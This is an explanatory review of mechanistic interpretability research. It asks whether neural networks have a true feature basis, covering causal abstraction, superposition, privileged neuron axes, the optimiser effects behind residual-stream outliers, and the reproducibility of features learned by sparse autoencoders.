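# Causal abstraction and the question of a true feature basis in neural networks

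## Features, directions and interventions: the background

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks turn inputs into outputs. Researchers can read and change every weight and intermediate value in a network, but they lack a description of it that a person can follow. So they redescribe the network in terms of features, which are variables that stand for something recognisable, such as "these two inputs are equal" or "the subject is plural".

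The numbers inside a network are not labeled, and there are infinitely many ways to regroup them into variables. Researchers disagree about whether one of these groupings is correct or whether a feature is any grouping that somebody chooses to read out. Causal abstraction, a theory of when a complicated system implements a simple algorithm, makes this dispute precise. The theory relies on some geometry and one kind of experiment, called an intervention.

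### Activation space and its coordinates

A neural network processes an input in layers of neurons. For a given input, each neuron takes one numerical value, its activation. The activations of a layer with n neurons therefore form a point in an n-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. With two neurons, this space is a plane, and an input that produces 3 on the first neuron and 1 on the second corresponds to the point (3, 1).

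The neuron basis is the coordinate system in which each axis is one neuron. A direction is any arrow in the space, and reading the activations along it means taking a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. With two neurons, for example, the point (3, 1) has the value 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). A single neuron is the special case (1, 0) or (0, 1). Several directions span a subspace, such as a plane in a thousand-dimensional space, and a subspace can hold a variable that needs more than one number.

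A rotation replaces all the axes at once. Each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones, distances and angles stay the same, and the reverse rotation restores the original numbers exactly. Other changes of coordinates bend the axes. For example, the rule that turns (a, b) into (a, b + a²) can also be reversed, by subtracting a², but the new second coordinate is not a weighted sum of the old ones, and the points that share a value of it lie on a curve. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use the term alignment map for a reversible change of coordinates, linear or nonlinear, that is used to match parts of a network to the variables of an algorithm.

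In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, much of the research concerns one activation space, the residual stream. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each position. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, that vector has 768 numbers. It starts as the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for its position. Each layer then adds the output of its attention heads, which move information between positions, and of its MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of ordinary neurons that works on one position at a time. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of everything added so far. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes how each MLP neuron reads the stream along one direction and writes to it along another.

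An MLP applies a non-linear function to each of its neurons separately, but no comparable operation picks out the 768 coordinate axes of the stream. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) therefore mostly reserve the word "neuron" for axes that the architecture treats specially.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Some neurons nearly track a single concept, such as those in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, that respond to curves. Many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which makes networks harder to interpret. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that fires for pictures of cats and for pictures of cars. Polysemantic neurons are also common in language models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that when Anthropic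 researchers inspected 50 random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet by hand, the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

Individual neurons may not correspond to single features for several reasons. The features may lie along perpendicular directions that do not coincide with the neurons, in which case a rotation would separate them. Noise during training, such as from randomly switching neurons off, may spread each feature over several neurons. Or the network may have more features than neurons, as the superposition hypothesis proposes.

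Superposition relies on the fact that a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues showed that a small network can use extra directions even in two dimensions. They trained it to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When all the features were usually active, the network represented the two most important ones on separate axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

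Features arranged this way interfere with each other. Neighbouring arrows in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also produces a reading of about 0.31 along each of its two neighbours and −0.81 along the other two arrows. The network's last step sets negative values to zero, and a constant offset can suppress the small positive ones. This works as long as few features are active together, which is more likely when each feature is rare.

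A layer in superposition has more features than axes, so no rotation can give every feature its own axis. Researchers instead have to look for a list of directions longer than the number of axes, and sparse autoencoders are a tool for finding one. Superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since they can also arise in networks that have enough neurons for all their features.

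### Presence and use

A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations. For example, a researcher can run many sentences through a network, record one layer's activations, and train a probe to predict from them whether each sentence's subject is plural. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the layer contains that information, but the network may not use it. A neuron could copy the subject's plurality perfectly and still have no effect on the rest of the network, because all its outgoing weights are zero. A probe would still read plurality from it without error. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review, describes this gap between what a probe can extract and what the network uses as a main limitation of the method.

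In an intervention, researchers change a network's activations, let the rest of the network run, and observe the output. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues deleted a property from a network's activations and measured the effect on the network's behaviour. As a control, they deleted the same number of randomly chosen directions, according to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026).

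Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, illustrate the difference with a language model that refuses some requests. A layer's activations might predict refusal only because an earlier layer encodes another concept that drives both, so prediction alone does not show that the later layer influences refusal. If overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer does influence refusal, at least on the prompts tested, but it is not necessarily *the* refusal mechanism.

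Causal abstraction depends on the interchange intervention, also called activation patching. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the source, and records the value of some part of its state, then runs the network on another input, the base, overwrites the same part with the recorded value, and lets the computation finish. The new value is therefore one that the network produces on some input. If the part holds a variable of a proposed algorithm, making the same swap in the algorithm should give the same output as the patched network.

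### The hierarchical equality task

Much of the work on causal abstraction uses a task from psychology. The subject sees four items, w, x, y and z, and has to decide whether the first pair and the last pair are either both equal or both unequal. The answer is (w = x) = (y = z), so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are True, while (A, B, C, C) is False because only the last pair is equal. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, trace this version to work by Premack in 1983. Psychologists value the task because it requires judging a relation between relations. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, but pigeons have not succeeded.

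Neural networks can do it too. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, trained a small one that makes no mistakes. But perfect answers leave open how the network reaches them, because several algorithms give the same answer on every input:

| Algorithm | Intermediate values | Last step |
|---|---|---|
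| Both relations | w = x, and y = z | Check whether the two values agree |
| Left relation | w = x | Compare y with z, then check the result against the stored value |
| First item | w | Do all the comparing |
| Relation and answer | w = x, and the final answer | Copy the answer |

The first three rows are the candidates that Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested. The last comes from Geiger, Harding and Icard.

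Interchange interventions can distinguish some of these algorithms. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, use the base input (triangle, triangle, triangle, square) and the source input (square, triangle, triangle, triangle), both of which have the answer False. The intervention replaces the base's value of "w = x" with the source's, which is False. In the "both relations" algorithm, the two stored values now agree, so the output changes to True. In "relation and answer", the same swap has no effect because the last step only copies the stored answer. A different source, (square, square, triangle, triangle), distinguishes "first item" from "both relations". Its first pair is equal, like the base's, so swapping "w = x" leaves the output False, while swapping w alone changes the base to (square, triangle, triangle, square) and the output to True.

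"Both relations" and "relation and answer" nevertheless carry the same information. Anyone who knows whether w = x and what the final answer is can work out whether y = z, which holds exactly when the other two values agree. A reversible recoding therefore converts one pair of variables into the other.

Something similar happens with the axes of activation space. Geiger, Wu and colleagues built a network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden neurons, which outputs True only when both inputs are 1. Its first step rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees. Its last step adds the two neurons' activations, subtracts 1.8, and outputs True if the result is positive. Suppose we test whether the first neuron represents the first input, using the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). The base produces activations of about (−0.34, 0.94) and the source (0.60, 1.28). Replacing the base's first activation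 with the source's gives (0.60, 0.94). The last step then yields −0.26, so the network outputs False. The test fails because changing the first input to 1 should have made the output True.

The experimenter can instead rotate the activations back by 20 degrees before the swap, so that the coordinates are the two inputs. Replacing the first one gives (1, 1), which becomes (0.60, 1.28) after the forward rotation. The final sum is 0.08, which counts as True, as the algorithm requires. The two tests use the same network and differ only in the coordinates in which the experimenter made the swap.

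### One true set of features?

The question is whether a network's activations contain one correct set of features, but researchers disagree about what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to count every function of the input as a feature, because "cat" and "car" seem to be features while "cat plus car" seems to be a mixture of two. They provisionally defined a feature as a property that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. Bereska and Gavves define features as units that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. Both definitions imply that some candidates are genuine features and others are compounds. Joshi and colleagues do not assume this; they call any subspace a feature and require further evidence to decide whether it means anything.

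One answer is that the neurons are the real variables. Sutter and colleagues describe this as the hypothesis that neurons form a privileged basis for encoding information, meaning a set of axes with some special status. Each variable of an algorithm would then have a separate group of neurons.

Much current research instead assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that the real variables are certain directions or linear subspaces, and that a neuron is at most a special case of a direction. If the hypothesis is true, the features already exist in the network, and researchers can find them by identifying the right rotation or, under superposition, the right long list of directions.

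On the remaining view, a set of features is correct only relative to a purpose and a choice of map. Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that whether a system implements an algorithm depends on which maps one allows for re-expressing its state, and that which of these maps give a good explanation depends on what the explanation is for, such as predicting behaviour on new inputs. The maps need not be linear, and Sutter and colleagues list as a separate hypothesis that networks may encode information in arbitrary non-linear subspaces. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues also want a theory that leaves the choice of units open, and they treat the usefulness of any particular choice as an empirical hypothesis that experiments can refute.

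## Whether individual neurons are special axes

The simplest candidate for a correct set of features is the list of neurons. Treating each neuron as a variable means using the identity as the alignment map. To defend that choice, one has to show that the neuron axes differ from the axes a random rotation would produce. Researchers call a basis privileged when its axes differ in this way, but they use the word for several different properties.

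A basis can stand out by architecture, when some operation in the network treats its axes differently from other directions. It can also stand out by recurrence, when independently trained networks end up with similar axes, or by content, when the axes match properties that people recognise, such as grammatical number. A fourth way is by causal role, when changing the value on one axis has a specific effect on the output that changing the value along a random direction does not. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) separates recurrence from content because one can check whether two networks share axes without knowing what the axes mean.

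A small example shows that neurons can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose a network receives two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and must output 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. One solution adds the hidden neurons ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Another uses ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(a + b − 1), and subtracts twice the second from the first. Both networks are right on all four inputs. In both, the ReLU singles out the neuron axes, every neuron affects the output, and every neuron has an easy description. The first network's neurons represent "only a is on" and "only b is on", and the second's represent "how many inputs are on" and "both inputs are on". But the axes do not recur across the two networks. Over the four inputs, the strongest correlation between any neuron of one network and any neuron of the other is −0.33.

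A neuron can also have content but no causal role, like the unconnected neuron that copies the subject's plurality. Conversely, Khosla and Williams (2023) note in *Soft Matching Distance* that most hidden units have no discernible meaning, yet networks still need them to perform well. Experiments are therefore needed to find which characteristics of a unit predict its contribution to classification, and *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) investigates this question.

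### The rotation argument

Consider two layers with no non-linearity between them. The matrix W₁ turns an input x into the activations W₁x, and W₂ turns those into the output W₂W₁x. For any rotation O,

W₂W₁x = (W₂O⁻¹)(OW₁)x,

because O⁻¹ undoes O. The network on the right has different weights and different activations, OW₁x, but computes the same function. A single neuron in such a layer could therefore represent any feature at all, as Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, point out.

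Suppose the hidden activations are (3, 1) and the next layer adds them to get 4. The rotation with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) turns them into (2.6, −1.8). If the next layer uses the weights 1.4 and −0.2, it gets 3.64 + 0.36 = 4, as before. If the hidden neurons have a ReLU, however, the same rotation changes the output. The ReLU leaves (3, 1) alone but turns (2.6, −1.8) into (2.6, 0), so the output drops to 3.64. New weights cannot restore the original output in general, since the second neuron now gives zero for every negative value. Reordering the neurons along with their outgoing weights still leaves the output unchanged, and so does multiplying a neuron by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number.

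Brown and colleagues tested whether training could compensate for this. They trained an image classifier to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images, and applied a random rotation to the first layer's values just before the non-linearity. Then they froze that layer, retrained everything after it, and repeated this layer by layer. The later layers could not undo the rotations. The error rose about as much as it did when the frozen layers had random weights, and it rose further the deeper the rotations went.

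In these experiments the non-linearity always acts along the neuron axes. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, separated the two by designing activation functions that act along other directions. Bird trained small autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image and reconstruct it. One had a layer of 24 neurons and applied tanh, a smooth squashing function, along 48 directions that were not the neuron axes. The method rotates a cone through the plane between two of the chosen directions and records the share of activation vectors inside it. In the trained networks this share rose and fell as the cone passed the chosen directions, while in the untrained ones it stayed very low.

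Bird found no clustering around the neuron axes when the activation function favoured other directions. So in these networks at least, neurons are special axes because of the activation function. The clustering was also uneven. In some planes, the share of the data near a given direction varied by around 90 percentage points, but in many it hardly changed. This may mean that a network uses only some of the available directions.

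### Outliers in the residual stream

The residual stream has no element-wise non-linearity, and every component reads from it through one matrix and writes to it through another, so we can rotate the whole stream and absorb the rotation into the matrices, as in the linear case. If the coordinates are arbitrary, a strong feature should spread over all d coordinates and contribute roughly 1/√d of its size to each. But in large transformers, some coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than any other.

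Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause of these outlier coordinates in a model with 200 million parameters. Its residual stream had 1,280 coordinates, of which 20 to 60 were outliers in a typical layer. They measured kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are. The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The model's activations had a much higher kurtosis, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

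They first suspected layer normalisation, the step that rescales the stream before each component reads it, because it treats coordinates individually. But the tails were just as heavy with a version that does not. They also suspected rounding errors, so they rotated the finished model by multiplying every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream by a rotation, and the loss barely changed. Finally, they trained new models with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the inside of each layer. These learned as well as the original, and the heavy tails disappeared from the stream. Transformers evidently do not need special axes in the stream, although ordinary training produces them.

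The remaining possible cause of special axes in the residual stream was Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers. Plain gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, so rotating the parameters, training, and rotating back gives the same model. Adam scales each weight's step by running statistics of that weight's gradients, so its updates depend on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with gradient descent with momentum. Under Adam, the excess kurtosis of the residual stream activations (the amount above 3, the value for a normal distribution) passed 100. Under gradient descent with momentum it stayed near 0, although reaching the same loss took about 16 times as many steps.

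This result comes from one small model trained on children's stories, but other work on Adam points the same way. Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that Adam trains transformers less well after random rotations of the parameter space. Rotating all of GPT-2's parameters together slowed training by 16%. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) analyses a simple model, a product of two matrices, whose loss stays the same when both matrices rotate together. Gradient descent and the newer optimiser Muon respect that symmetry, but Adam breaks it. A natural test would be to check whether language models trained with Muon still have outlier coordinates.

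Heavy tails show only that the stream's coordinates differ from random ones in how large their values get. A coordinate with huge values might still represent nothing recognisable, and it might not reappear in another training run.

### Neurons against random directions

The debate about what individual neurons represent began with image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used several methods to compare individual units in the high layers of networks with random weighted sums of those units, and found no distinction between them. They took this to suggest that the activation space as a whole, rather than the individual units, carries the meaning.

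In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested whether individual neurons are special axes by rotating the activations in a late layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained to recognise scenes. They rotated the activations by increasing amounts and counted the distinct visual concepts that matched an axis. Rotation should change which concepts match but not how many if interpretable directions are common everywhere in activation space, whereas the number should fall if learning settles on special axes. Because the rotation comes after the layer's non-linearity, the remaining layers can undo it exactly. The network's outputs therefore stay the same, and any change in the count comes from the choice of axes.

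The count fell after rotation. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), the longer account, reports that rotation significantly reduced interpretability both in the network trained on scenes and in one trained on objects. For most concepts examined individually, the best single unit was also a better detector than the best axis of the rotated layer. The result depends on which concepts people labeled beforehand, since a unit that tracks an unlabeled concept is not counted. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the view that any direction is as good as a neuron.

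### Do separately trained networks share axes?

We can test whether the same basis recurs across training runs without a list of concepts. Brown and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights and searched for the reordering of one network's neurons that best matched the other's. Matched neurons would behave almost identically if training always led to the same basis, but the match was far from that close, and widening a network 32-fold hardly improved it. Except in the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones. Agreement rose considerably when the second network started with a few early layers copied from the first and frozen, so much of the difference between runs seems to depend on what happens in those layers.

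Khosla and Williams came to a more favourable conclusion using what they call the soft matching score:

s(X, Y) = max over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ · corr(xᵢ, yⱼ).

Here xᵢ and yⱼ are the responses of neuron i in one network and neuron j in the other to the same set of inputs, and Pᵢⱼ is the weight on that pair. The weights can't be negative, and those for each neuron in the first network must add up to 1/Nₓ, where Nₓ is the number of neurons in that network. The same rule applies to the second network, using its own number of neurons. When the networks are the same size, the best P pairs the neurons one to one, and the score is the average correlation within the pairs. When they differ in size, the best P splits neurons' weight among several partners.

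The constraint prevents a large network from scoring as a perfect match for every smaller network it contains. Suppose two networks of three neurons each have nothing in common, and a third network contains copies of all six neurons. If each neuron in the small networks were simply paired with its best partner in the large one, both small networks would match the large one perfectly. Soft matching, which applies the constraint, gives each a score of 0.5.

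Khosla and Williams then rotated one network of each pair in small steps and recalculated the score. The score fell steadily in both early and late layers, whether the two networks differed in their starting weights, architecture or training images. This is consistent with the results of Brown and colleagues, who measured the distance from a perfect match and compared trained networks with untrained ones. Two networks can have quite different axes that are still closer to each other than randomly rotated axes would be.

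Later work extends the finding to brains and to hearing. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report axes that are consistent between individuals, between artificial networks with different architectures and objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. The full study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. The researchers also found that these axes require fewer active neurons and less wiring for later stages to read them.

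### Twelve language models

De Varda and colleagues asked the same question about the residual stream of language models, where the architecture gives little reason to expect shared axes. They studied twelve models from six families, including four sizes of GPT-2, three sizes of Mamba (which is not a transformer), and models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia series.

Their procedure starts with a set of sentences or words and a target, such as the stream of another model. On one part of the data, it pairs each unit of the target with the single axis of the model that correlates with it most strongly, positively or negatively. On held-out data, it measures the correlation within each pair and averages these correlations to get a score. It then repeats these steps with the model's axes rotated partway towards a random orientation, and finally all the way to it. Rotations preserve distances,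 so a difference in the score can come only from the axes. Each result is an average over ten random rotations.

To compare models, de Varda and colleagues recorded activations for 627 sentences and matched Pythia-160M with each of the other models and with a copy of itself trained from a different random seed. The average correlation was 0.27 on the native axes, meaning the model's own coordinates, and 0.25 after a full rotation, with a drop in every pair. The two Pythia models were the most similar, at 0.30, but rotation lowered their correlation about as much as it did for the other pairs.

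The second target was the human brain. Nine people had read the same sentences in a scanner, and each small region of their language network served as a target unit. The third target was a set of linguistic properties, ranging from whether an invented word has a correct ending to how pleasant people find a word's meaning.

| Target | Native minus random | Models in which native axes did better |
|---|---|---|
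| Other language models | 0.021 | 12 of 12 pairs |
| Brain responses, 384 sentences | 0.011 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain responses, 243 sentences | 0.019 | 12 of 12 |
| Endings of invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Category membership of words | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| Ratings of sensory qualities | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| Ratings of emotional qualities | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

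These gaps are small. Scrambling the axes lowers the correlation between models from 0.27 to 0.25, so more than nine tenths of it remains. A correlation of 0.27 accounts for about 7% of the variation in a target unit, and one of 0.25 for about 6%. The statistical test gives p = 0.0005 for the comparison between models, which is the lowest value it can produce with twelve pairs, because all twelve differences have the same sign. The pairs are not independent, since Pythia-160M is in every one.

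The native axes still did better than random rotations on average for every target, at all four depths in the network that de Varda and colleagues checked separately. If the coordinates were arbitrary, they would lose to a random rotation about half the time. Training also strengthens the effect. In Pythia models of five sizes, the gap between native and random axes grew from about 0.003 before training, too small to tell from zero, to about 0.014 by the end, with most of the growth late in training. The evidence supports a weak preference for the native axes, which refutes the claim that they are arbitrary but is far too weak to justify reading a model's variables off its coordinates.

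De Varda and colleagues used gradient descent to find the rotation that aligned best with each target. In all twelve models, this rotation aligned better than the native axes with every target. The gap was large when the targets were other models or linguistic properties and smaller when the target was the brain. With all the language-responsive regions included, for example, the scores for random, native and optimal axes were 0.037, 0.044 and 0.057 in one brain experiment and 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067 in the other. The native axes were therefore about a third of the way from random to optimal. De Varda and colleagues call such axes partially canonical.

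The optimal rotation depends on which properties someone chose to look for, so finding it does not establish a true basis. A single rotation served all sixteen linguistic tasks almost as well as sixteen separate ones, so one basis can accommodate all the properties. But the tasks involve only 23 variables in total, and the residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions. If a rotation gives each variable its own axis, the other 745 axes can still be rotated among themselves.

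It is uncertain why the stream should have even a weak preference for its native axes. De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam may lead some coordinates to take most of their input from a few MLP neurons. Those neurons have a non-linearity, and if they converge across models, the coordinates could inherit their behaviour. Nobody has tested this yet. De Varda and colleagues also fitted a linear readout for each linguistic property and found that, in every model, the weights were concentrated on fewer coordinates in the native basis than after rotation. Such a code might reduce interference between features, but they did not measure it. The native axes come much closer to the optimum in vision networks and in the sensory areas of the brain than in language models. They speculate that this is because language requires the same activations to serve more purposes at once.

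### Circuits made of neurons

The most direct evidence about causal role concerns the MLP neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, which are small sets of units that account for a particular behaviour. They studied subject-verb agreement, such as continuing "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". They ranked units by their estimated effect on the model's preference between the two verbs, kept the highest-ranked ones, and replaced the activations of all the others with their averages. If the circuit is good, the model keeps its preference after this replacement and loses it when the circuit's activations are averaged instead.

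Arora and colleagues built some circuits from MLP activations, the values just after the non-linearity, and others from MLP outputs, which another matrix has mixed into the coordinates of the residual stream. The circuits built from outputs had to be about 100 times larger. The rotation argument predicts that they would be larger, since only the activations have an element-wise non-linearity. But the factor of 100 is an imperfect measure of what the axes contribute, because the matrix also reduces the number of dimensions.

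About 200 MLP neurons were enough for a nearly perfect circuit, which made neuron circuits as small as those built from the features of sparse autoencoders trained on the same model. This was true only when the units were ranked with a newer method called RelP. With integrated gradients, the more common method, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger.

Single neurons could also have large effects. Arora and colleagues asked a version of the model 50 questions, such as what the capital of the state containing Dallas is. Rescaling one neuron in layer 23 switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state for most of the questions. But the circuit for the Dallas question had 257 neurons. The researchers hand-picked 23 that had meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Rescaling the group for the concept "state" did not change the top answer.

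## Whether sparse autoencoders recover one set of features

The strong claim about features in superposition is that each network has one correct list of feature directions. According to this claim, the list is complete, every activation vector is a sum of a few entries, no entry breaks down into simpler ones, and a good enough method would recover the list.

In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024), an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, contrasts the strong claim that networks represent all features as directions with the weak claim that they represent some or many features this way. Smith considers the weak claim well supported, but finding many features that are directions does not show that all of them are. The strong claim matters in practice because some researchers have hoped to list every feature in a model and check whether each one is safe.

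### What the sparsity penalty does

The usual tool for finding the list is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of numbers z, most of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum:

x̂ = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + zₘwₘ + b.

Each w is a direction of length 1, b is a constant offset, and the m directions together form the dictionary. Researchers call an entry in the dictionary a latent, which leaves open whether it is a feature of the model. In the original version, training minimises

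‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ), with every z at least 0.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second, the L1 penalty, increases the loss when latents are active. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest values of z for each input.

Reconstruction alone does not determine a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. For example, the point (3, 4) is exactly 3 times the first neuron axis plus 4 times the second, but it is also exactly 5 times the direction (0.6, 0.8). The second description has one active latent instead of two, and its sparsity penalty is proportional to 5 rather than 7. If many activations lie along (0.6, 0.8), training will therefore tend to put a latent there.

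The sparsity penalty can also lead an SAE to merge features that the network represents separately. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions, and a blue square activates both at strength 1. Using a separate latent for each adds 2 to the sparsity penalty, while a single "blue square" latent pointing halfway between the two directions adds only √2. An SAE with enough latents can therefore lower its penalty by learning all nine combinations instead of the six features.

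### Larger dictionaries

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. To test completeness, they moved latents between SAEs of different sizes, which they call stitching. They used eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 small, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 latents. If adding a latent from a larger SAE improves the smaller one's reconstruction, the smaller SAE was missing that information. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already had the information and the added latent duplicates it.

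The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 with no close counterpart in the one with 768. One of these was for the phrase "make sure". Where it was active, the smaller SAE's error was 22% higher than elsewhere, and the larger SAE's error was 13% higher.

Larger SAEs added latents that smaller ones had missed, which alone would not threaten the strong claim. But they also replaced some latents with more specific ones, and some of the replacements resembled several of the old latents at once. To see whether such latents were compounds, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose data are the dictionary directions of another SAE. It described 49,152 latents with 2,304 meta-latents, using about four for each latent. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, electricity, German things and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions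 of a latent's meta-latents, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini picked the correct latent out of five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein latent may also contain something specific to Einstein. The meta-latents may not be atomic either, since they come from the same kind of training. They closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which suggests that a larger dictionary becomes more complete partly by making its latents less atomic.

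*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must satisfy under the L1 objective. One condition is that no latent can be active only when another latent is active. A network might well have a general feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, and a second feature for digits in base64. An optimal SAE cannot have a separate latent for each, so it splits the general feature into narrower ones, as Anthropic researchers had observed. The splitting is therefore weak evidence about whether the network has a general feature. Dorrell also shows that as dictionaries become extremely wide, every direction in which a data point lies gets its own latent, so the objective has no natural point at which the list of features is complete.

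### Different random seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the dictionary size fixed and changed only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, choosing the pairs to maximize overall similarity. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each (an angle of at most about 45 degrees).

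When SAEs with 131,000 latents were trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, only 30% of the latents were shared. For smaller SAEs on the much smaller Pythia-160M, 42% were shared. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no match in any of the others. Some of these unmatched latents had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The overlap also shrank as dictionaries grew, although it should have grown if larger SAEs were converging on a fixed set of features.

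One reply attributes the inconsistency to the method. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, chose the settings that gave the most consistent results, and reached an average cosine similarity of 0.80 between paired latents. The similarity ranged from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most frequent, and about one pair in six was below 0.58.

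The two studies disagree about which SAEs are more stable. Song and colleagues found TopK the most consistent type, along with a close variant, whereas Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more. They used different measures and different parts of the network, so the results are hard to compare directly. A larger study, by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, supports Paulo and Belrose. For each latent in an SAE, they estimated how often a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 appears in other training runs. They call a latent stable if this happens in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it happens in at most 5%. These are some of their results for a layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents per SAE:

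| Type of SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| L1 penalty | 91 | 86% | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

The type of SAE matters even when two SAEs explain the same share of the variance, as the second and third rows show. More training reduced the unstable share of the main TopK SAE until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

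A dictionary can be stable without being correct. Principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, gives the same directions on every run, whatever the network's features are. But the stability of SAEs does depend on what the network has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply. Automatically written explanations of the latents could still score well, so a convincing explanation is weaker evidence than recurrence that a latent reflects something the network learned.

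### Unstable latents and the subspaces they span

Unstable latents have little effect individually. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted latents from the SAE's reconstruction, fed the result back into GPT-2, and measured how much worse it predicted the next token. Unstable latents are active on 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%, so they deleted four unstable latents for every stable one. Deleting the stable latents still worsened predictions far more. The unstable latents mostly tracked spelling, such as words beginning with "Tor", while the stable ones more often tracked phrases such as "so as to" or classes of words such as reflexive pronouns.

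This link between importance and stability has a large exception. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines five models whose activations vary mostly along one direction. Only 5% to 11% of the 50 most important latents in their SAEs recurred across seeds, compared with 47% to 63% of the whole dictionary. A few enormous activation values caused this instability. Removing the dominant direction from the SAE's input raised the recurrence of the top latents to between 73% and 99.5%.

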